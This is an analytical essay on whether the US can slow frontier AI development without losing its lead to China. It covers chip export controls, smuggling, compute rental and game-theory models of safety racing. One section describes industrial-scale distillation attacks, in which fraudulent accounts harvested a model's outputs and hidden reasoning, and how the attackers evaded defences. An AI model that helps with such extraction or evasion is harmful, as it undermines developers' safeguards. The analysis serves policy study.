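Gan took the 12 months from AI Futures Project, whose researchers reached it by judgement, and worked backwards to the 80%. The calculations therefore don't show that China would need 12 months, and someone who doubts that figure has no reason to accept the 80%. The formula is useful because it shows that, for the US to have a year before China catches up, about four-fifths of China's present speed must come from American work.

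IFP's figures offer a rough check on AI Futures Project's estimate of a year. If compute alone would put China 13 months behind, Chinese developers using only their own compute would reach today's American level in about 13 months, which is close to that estimate. If the American compute advantage is fivefold, the same reasoning gives 7.5 months, so a fair range is seven or eight months to a little over a year.

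### How slowly can the leader go?

A leader that slows down may never lose its place, according to Gan, if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research speed, *a*. When the leader moves faster than *a*, the gap shrinks towards a size at which diffusion is so weak that the follower can only match the leader's pace. If the leader moves more slowly than *a*, the follower overtakes it if both continue for long enough.

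In the 80% case, if the leader slowed to half speed, its six-month lead would shrink and level off at a little over two months. At a quarter of its normal speed, it would keep a lead of less than half a month. At a tenth, which is below the threshold, the follower would pass it after about 16 months.

In Gan's fuller simulation, the leader keeps its place as long as it spends at least about 0.86% of its compute on improving its models, compared with 50% at full speed. This share is enough because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's full pace, and Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so a large cut in compute causes a much smaller cut in speed. If the leader spends only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

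No government should aim for that threshold, though, because a leader just above it has almost no lead and no time to respond to a surprise. AI Futures Project responds to the fear of China by arguing that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That works only if someone notices in time, and a company that restarts needs perhaps three months to train a new model. In Gan's simulation, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months at a 5% research share, which leaves some room, but it falls close to zero at 0.86%.

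A leader can also be overtaken and still win. In one of Gan's runs, the leader stops for three years while the follower keeps going. The follower passes it, but the leader restarts with far more compute and is still the first to build AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, in month 40. Once ahead, the follower has no one to learn from and must rely on its own slow research. Gan leaves out a further advantage for the former leader, which could copy Chinese models in turn, especially if Chinese companies kept releasing their weights.

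### One 90-day wait, and two a year

Under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, researchers keep using the previous model, so the company's research slows but doesn't stop. It runs at two-thirds of its potential speed if the new model would have made research 1.5 times as fast, and at a third if the new model would have made it three times as fast.

Gan does not work out this case, but his simpler formula can be used for it. The table shows the lead in months, starting at six, for the 80% case and for a follower that gains nothing from the leader.

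| Leader's speed during the wait | After one 90-day wait, 80% from diffusion | After one 90-day wait, no diffusion | Two waits a year, 80% from diffusion | Two waits a year, no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 5.2 | 5 | settles at 4.5 to 5 | gone after 33 months |
| One-third | 4.4 | 4 | settles at 3 to 4 | gone after 15 months |
| Complete stop | 3.5 | 3 | settles at 1.5 to 3 | gone after 9 months |

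A single wait hardly threatens the lead in any row. The two kinds of follower differ mainly in whether the leader regains the lost ground. A follower that depends on diffusion has less to learn when the gap is narrower, so the leader recovers half of the lost ground in about five months after the wait. If the follower does its own research at the leader's normal speed, the leader never recovers the lost ground, and each further wait shrinks the lead a little more.

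The case for repeated waits therefore depends much more on the follower's own research than the case for a single wait does. The risk also grows over time, because as each new model brings a bigger speed-up, the leader moves to lower rows of the table. At a third of normal speed, even the follower that depends on diffusion halves the lead for part of each year.

AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It points out that customers would then get new models before the developers' own researchers could use them, and it likes this because it gives society time to adjust. But a Chinese company that bought access through a middleman could use the newest American model for research that its maker was not yet allowed to do with it. A government could avoid this by requiring companies to delay each model's release until its maker may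 use it for research.

### What if a few months decide everything?

Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead far more valuable than these calculations suggest. In Gan's simulation, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a follower three months behind when the leader finishes has made only about half the progress. If the first country to finish could stop the other, a lead that narrowed from six months to three would still be enough, but the leader would have very little margin for error.

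Epoch AI thinks AI-run research could widen the gap even at a constant compute ratio. If it does, the leader loses more by slowing down than the table shows, because it also gives up the larger lead it would have gained. Amodei's supporters could answer that this rapid growth from AI-run research is what they want to slow.

Self-improvement may also help the follower. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they distil, just as AI is about to accelerate research. The Chinese company MiniMax already says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Much of the known copying has targeted abilities that AI research needs. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and Anthropic's models that Anthropic disclosed in February, and that it mainly sought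 the ability to carry out programming tasks. A follower with a good enough coding model could raise its own research speed, *a*, while the leader waited.

A shortage of chips limits how fast a follower can catch up. An older post by the AI Futures Project estimated that even a thousandfold increase in research talent, with each new AI researcher as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times faster, because researchers would run out of compute to test their ideas. China has fewer chips for such tests.

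### What if China needs less help?

If Chinese developers could replace American help quickly, the time they need to catch up would move towards six months. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils models, gives reasons to think they could. Developers mostly use distilled data to start the later stages of training, and the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, which each company has to do for itself. China also has plenty of experts who could write training data. The writer suspects that Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper and easier than employing experts.

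The benefit of distillation also varies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that it can greatly improve an ability that a company has not yet learned to train for, but that most distillation is routine processing of data the company already has. Z.ai, too, has shown signs of independent progress. It says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model match models three to four times its size.

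A halt in America would slow some Chinese work more than other work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that losing distillation mainly slows the updates between flagship models, because distillation is used in the later stages of training. The flagships themselves depend on huge initial training runs, which require a lot of compute. A Chinese company with enough chips could keep building larger models while the Americans waited, and eventually overtake them.

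This evidence makes the 80% figure look more like the optimistic end of the range for someone who wants to slow down, though it doesn't show that Chinese developers would progress as fast alone as they do now. A share of 40 to 60% is at least as easy to defend. In Gan's simulation, a follower would then catch up in seven and a half to nine months, which is still longer than the lead.

### Limits that could make the danger worse

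Even a slowdown that preserves the lead can backfire if the rival races on. Gan simulated several American policies and calculated the chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, in either country. He assumed a 75% chance for an American company developing at full speed without a rival. That figure comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, so the comparisons between policies matter more than the percentages. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. The right-hand column assumes that both countries keep going until they finish.

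| American policy while China races | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause of 12 months, with compute moved to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for improving models, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on the estimated danger per month | 97% | 99% |

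The two policies at the bottom reduce the danger from American AI but increase the total danger. They slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to build equally powerful AI with less safety research behind it. A limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period, so the follower has less chance to catch up during the most dangerous months.

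This contradicts AI Futures Project's advice, which is to slow down late, when there is more danger to avoid and researchers have better AI to help them. Slowing late makes sense if China slows too. If it doesn't, Gan's results favour an early pause or a steady limit on compute. They also raise concerns about Amodei's wait of two or three months, which is a mild version of the rule on older models.

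The warning assumes that the danger ends once one country finishes. If both countries carry on instead, the rule on older models and the monthly cap no longer make the total risk higher than in a full-speed race. But every policy in the table then leaves the chance of catastrophe above 85%, because China's AI can go wrong whatever the United States does.

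## Which measures hold a follower back instead of the leader?

Some AI regulation aims to widen the lead. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and American companies try to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. Amodei sees such measures as part of slowing down safely, and Qian quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". Qian worries that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for putting off limits on speed.

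### What the chip controls restrict

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell its most advanced AI chips and chipmaking technology to China. Nvidia and others then designed chips that fell just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. A year later officials tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

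In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it, but took another 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not legally buy.

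### How chips still reach China

Smugglers mostly deal in whole servers, which they route through intermediary companies in third countries. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is more than a typical nuclear reactor generates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that he told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believes it happens.

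Renting out computing capacity looked legal until recently. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised that it was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models. Most of the foreign data centres known to have Chinese tenants are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

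BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop companies from getting around the chip controls in this way. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

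BIS now says that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a surprise to the companies concerned, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for the power to regulate such rentals. A sudden reinterpretation makes foreign companies less willing to rely on American rules, even if the new rule is sensible.

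Chinese companies can also buy some chips openly. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if it paid the government 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. By the end of May 2026 officials had approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. Deliveries may have been much lower, because Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 to create demand for Chinese chips.

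A fourth route is to design a chip in China and have a foreign factory make it. Factories and packaging firms could often certify for themselves that such a chip did not need a licence. The November rule narrows that option, and ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

### How much compute the controls withhold

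In late 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) projected how American policy would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. With no chip sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would have about 31 times as much compute as China. Smuggling would reduce the ratio to about 10, and open sales would reduce it to about two. IFP later estimated that each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead. At that rate, smuggling would shorten the American lead by roughly five months, and open sales would shorten it by another seven or eight.

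Those numbers are large compared with the delays most safety rules would cause. For example, making a company wait 60 days before using a new model for research would set the company back perhaps 20 to 40 days. Anyone who opposes that wait because every month counts has a stronger reason to oppose open chip sales.

*Chip-Exportkontrollen* gives newer figures, citing an IFP forecast that China will have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips by the end of 2026 and add 1.3 million in 2027. Rented chips would have supplied about half of the 2027 growth, so even a perfect ban on new rentals would leave China adding about 650,000. American officials approved nearly 900,000 chips for sale, which would amount to roughly half of China's 2026 total if they all arrived. Sales policy therefore matters at least as much as the rental rule.

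These totals are uncertain. IFP and ChinaTalk both estimate that China rents about a fifth of its compute, but ChinaTalk puts the rented amount at roughly 1.2 million H100s and IFP's numbers imply about 400,000.

ChinaTalk also modelled how much the rental rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of compute. Each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would require the rule to stop about half. The effect on Chinese models would be smaller, since Chinese developers can partly make up for missing chips by learning from American models.

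Whether the rule stops half depends on enforcement. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in a feed or an online shop. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The rule also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent compute inside the United States. The Treasury and the National Security Council had the rule written, but the Commerce Department must enforce it, and Commerce faces accusations that it stalled a crackdown on diverted chips.

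Chinese companies still seem to expect real effects. VOA cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who expects that losing all foreign compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

### The case for selling chips to China

Huang and his allies in Silicon Valley argue that export controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that Trump accepted this argument despite opposition from parts of his own government. Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued similarly in 2025 that if Nvidia sells China good chips but not its best, Huawei earns less money for research and Chinese programmers keep writing software for American hardware.

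Some people who call safety rules a gift to China have also favoured selling it chips. The two positions are consistent if winning means that the world runs on American technology, because safety rules and export controls both reduce what American companies can sell. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that a lead of a few months is precious. A defender of chip sales could answer that controls add a few months to the lead now but create a stronger competitor later.

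Some evidence supports that answer. Huawei says it will finish its next AI chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls forced China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry, and note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed as the controls tightened over three years.

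But Chinese developers stayed close partly by renting and smuggling American chips and distilling American models. The narrow gap is therefore also evidence that the controls leaked, and we can't tell from it how far behind China would be under tight controls.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) replies that China began investing heavily in its chip industry years before the export controls. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output may still grow over that period, because Nvidia's production is growing rapidly. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

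Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the H200 is better evidence, because it shows that China wants its own chips even when it can get American ones. So sales would bring in money and give Chinese developers better hardware for a few years, but China would not depend on American chips for long. The controls probably speed up Chinese chipmaking somewhat, but that is a weak reason to sell unless sales would slow it considerably. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, so, like Nvidia, it has an interest in the outcome.

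Lost revenue is the most certain cost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. Other customers will replace some of this revenue, because AI chips and the memory they need are in short supply worldwide. But data centres in Southeast Asia now have spare capacity.

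Weaker influence abroad is harder to measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They blame American restrictions for the change, but developers also choose these models because they are cheap. Licence requirements for exporting chips to Singapore or Brazil may matter more, since they make it harder for friendly countries to build data centres on American chips.

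Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the estimate is right, American companies could slow down for much longer than they can now. It assumes that officials close most of the gaps in the controls, which they haven't done in four years.

### Stopping distillation

Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and some let customers do it too. American companies object when competitors secretly distil their models on a huge scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That September, Anthropic also accused Zhipu, and OpenAI linked part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

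The US government has backed the companies. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) quotes a White House memorandum from April that describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. A House committee unanimously passed a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible.

China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to contain Chinese industry. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that American companies have also used other people's work, citing the pirated books in their training data and a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data for its own model.

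Most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. But the amount of data they describe would be useful to any developer. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The dataset of worked examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 had an estimated 6.4 billion. Nobody can measure the benefit directly, because that would mean training the same model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

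In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new protections had cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and made it much harder to extract Claude's reasoning, with fewer than one false alarm in a thousand. Even at that rate, a company with millions of honest customers could still obstruct thousands of them.

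It matters a great deal whether the tokens available to distillers are cut by 90% or 99%. If the cut applied to the whole amount in the February accusation, between 1.5 and 40 billion tokens would remain. The upper figure is six times the size of DeepSeek's R1 dataset.

Distillers can partly evade these protections, and they adapt quickly. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI has also seen evasion methods change in response to its defences. Once one Chinese company has learned something from an American model, others can learn it from the Chinese one. American companies will therefore have to keep renewing their protections. One good result in October is weak evidence of how well they will work a year later.

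A law could help companies stop distillation attacks. CNAS explains that each company sees only the activity on its own systems, and that legal limits and privacy duties make it hard to share warnings during an attack. IFP estimates that distillation is worth about six and a half months to China. If that is right, even partly preventing it could restore more of the lead than a testing rule would take away.

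### Limits on who may use American models

A blunter way to stop foreigners from copying or misusing a model is to keep them from using it. The Commerce Department tried this in June with an order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic already blocked users in China, so the order mainly cut off other foreigners, including customers in allied countries.

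The order was also a problem for American laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born, and argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of these laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. They overstate the effect, since many foreign-born engineers have become citizens, but locking out even a fifth of the staff would be a serious loss and would slow research in the country whose lead the order was meant to protect.

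Other developers besides Z.ai also took advantage of the order. Two days later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as coming "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. But frontier models take longer than a few days to build, so the order can explain how these models were marketed but not why they exist. The lasting damage is more likely to come from customers who now keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve. Palantir, an American defence contractor, has publicly advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

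A narrower rule than the June order could require companies to verify their largest customers' identities. That would make mass copying harder without cutting off users such as a hospital in Canada.

### Rules that do both jobs

Model weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take, because whoever has them can use the model's full abilities and remove its safeguards. Requiring companies to guard them protects the lead and keeps dangerous models away from criminals. Companies already have reasons to protect their weights, but they bear only part of the harm from a theft, so they will probably spend less on security than the country would want.

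The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a step in this direction by requiring licences to export the weights of closed models and setting security obligations for approved foreign data centres, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. Officials never enforced the controls on weights, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule repealed them. The November rule also made it harder for Chinese developers to rent compute, and ChinaTalk warns that developers who lose rented chips may try harder to steal American weights and research secrets.

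Security duties slow the leader a little. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to improve security, and researchers work more slowly when they need permission to handle a model. But these measures also protect against a theft that could wipe out the whole lead in a day.

Chip location checks are another example. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, and on November 30 the company said it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use the software. It already monitors more than 100,000 processors. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips and reports of diversion. Nvidia has opposed the bill, but lawmakers may attach it to the annual defence bill they expect to pass in December.

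Such checks would detect a server moved from Malaysia to China. They would not reveal that a Chinese company is using a server in Malaysia over the internet, so the rental rule also needs checks on customers. A government that wanted to limit the compute used in training could use the same information to find large groups of chips and send inspectors there.

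## Does competition make developers take less care?

Export controls and defences against distillation can give the leading country more time, but companies decide how to use that time. American companies are racing each other as well as China, and many supporters of regulation think the race among American companies is the greater danger. A company that builds a powerful AI first keeps most of the rewards, but if it causes a catastrophe by hurrying, its competitors and the public suffer too. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore take more risk than it would if it bore all the harm.

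### Why skimping on safety pays

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

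A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the teams mind losing to each other. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams compete and that none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team with safety level *s* considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

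1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
3. It would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams cut safety until further cuts would no longer benefit them. They settle at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between teams, *n* is the number of teams and μ is how much skill matters in the race. If that value is above 1, they choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skimping on safety gains a team little when skill decides the race.

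The paper also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes things worse, because a team that learns it is weak can win only by skimping on safety. When everybody can see the ranking, a leader with a margin of Δ over the second team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, which is just low enough that the second team would not gain by taking bigger risks to overtake. The leader therefore takes less care the closer its rival is.

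In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, but it can also reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to skimp on safety. The model's biggest simplification is that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

### What a common speed limit would change

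*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under one rule. The model covers the same period as Gan's simulation of the race with China, ending with AI that beats human scientists in every field, but it has three American companies and no foreign rival. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

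The comparison depends on how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before anyone accepts it. If one rule binds all three companies, none falls behind the others, and a delay only postpones their profits. Gan sets the cost of that wait at 0.25% a month, so the companies should accept any delay that lowers the danger by more than that.

A company deciding alone needs a reduction of about 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which triples the 0.25% to 0.75%. The other 7.5% comes from the prize, because a month's delay gives its two rivals a better chance of winning. These are the results:

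| Arrangement | Compute used to improve models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, common rule, no maximum delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

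One company acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it cuts research to 0.06% of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. A voluntary agreement among all three would break down, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which asks companies for safety checks but doesn't limit their speed. Suppose the checks led every company to use 25% of its compute for safety research instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. But safer methods make speed less dangerous, so the companies would also raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

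These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on improving models, then chose a prize strong enough to make them do it. Gan also assumed a 75% danger, as in the simulation of the race with China. If the danger is 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but companies have less reason to slow down, and the prize explains less of their haste. Below about 12%, companies in the model race even without a prize, because their wish for early profits and their neglect of the harm to others are enough.

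The model's common rule is also unrealistically slow. Its 69-month period is more than four years longer than the race, and a foreign rival would not wait. The version limited to 12 months is more relevant, since that is about the most optimistic estimate of how long China would need to catch up.

In the model, complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, as Gan points out, publication would also help foreign developers, an effect the model leaves out.

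### When companies slow down without a rule

Companies can sometimes restrain themselves because they watch each other and can change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible once the best model is more advanced than safety research can handle, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms care only about profits, and a disaster would end profits for both.

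A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own model improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both race, each one's profit therefore grows at α − β. Racing adds (1 − *g*) to the speed they could safely manage, so comparing the average danger of a race, λ, with these rates gives three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays for both firms even after counting the danger, and they race.
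- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and moving at the pace of safety research are stable. Each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will, so a permanent race is not stable.

The middle case fits what company leaders say about themselves. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so". Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced, and that small loss is enough to keep both racing.

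Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms reveal new models only after a delay, a firm that abandons restraint can build up a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. Companies do keep new models to themselves for weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which is a reason to put outside evaluators inside the companies.

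This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that knowledge increases the danger, but the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In the older one, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, while in the newer one, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can hold back if their rivals do.

Distrust can also keep firms racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) supposes that each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if neither is a fanatic. Faster monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire, because a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

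*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, more of its resources go to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect to lose by it on average. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

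The same reasoning gives companies an honest motive for wanting rules, so their support for regulation is not necessarily an attempt at regulatory capture. It also supports limiting the industry to a few well-funded firms, which critics of the big companies would strongly oppose. In this model, an industry with few firms is safer, and giving those firms more resources can make them safer still, because they spend part of the money on safety. With many firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

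### Why models of countries disagree

Two papers from May 2026 apply game theory to competing countries and reach opposite conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes that countries will race however terrible the possible catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if losing control of AI would be bad enough.

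A simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' set-up can produce both results. Two equally capable countries each choose to race or to pause and take full precautions. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which costs both countries *C*. A country that races always beats one that pauses. Each country's expected payoff is then:

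| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Country races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 whatever the size of *C*, because the country faces the same 15% danger either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If the rival pauses, the danger exists only if the country races. Racing is then better only if *C* is less than about 2.3, so a country should pause too if it thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good.

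The disagreement is therefore mostly about what each country expects of the other. Tan assumes that the race has started and the rival will continue, while Roussel and colleagues let both countries choose.

Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which is doubtful if capabilities spread within months. And the danger cancels out only if a second racer adds none. If each racing country had its own 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, two racers would create a danger of about 28%, and *C* would matter again. Separate risks seem the better assumption, because AI systems escaping control in one country would not make the other country's systems any safer.

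Roussel and colleagues also find that a country far ahead may take full precautions and still expect to win, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. They chose the 15% figure themselves, based on surveys of researchers. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their argument about which assumptions matter holds whatever the true percentage is.

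### What people do when they fall behind

Researchers have tested some of this on people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game devised by Domingos and Han. Two players each choose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps in every round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front wins a prize, but each unsafe move raises a player's own chance of losing everything at the end.

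*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind in a game of this kind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players' choices also depended on whether their opponent had just played safe. Under Domingos and Han's rules, an unsafe player risks only its own winnings, so players can be tempted to skimp on safety even when the danger falls only on themselves. Players in a game are a weak guide to companies with safety teams and lawyers, but the result suggests that the most reckless developer will often be one that is trying to catch up.

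### What companies have done

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. The company removed that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

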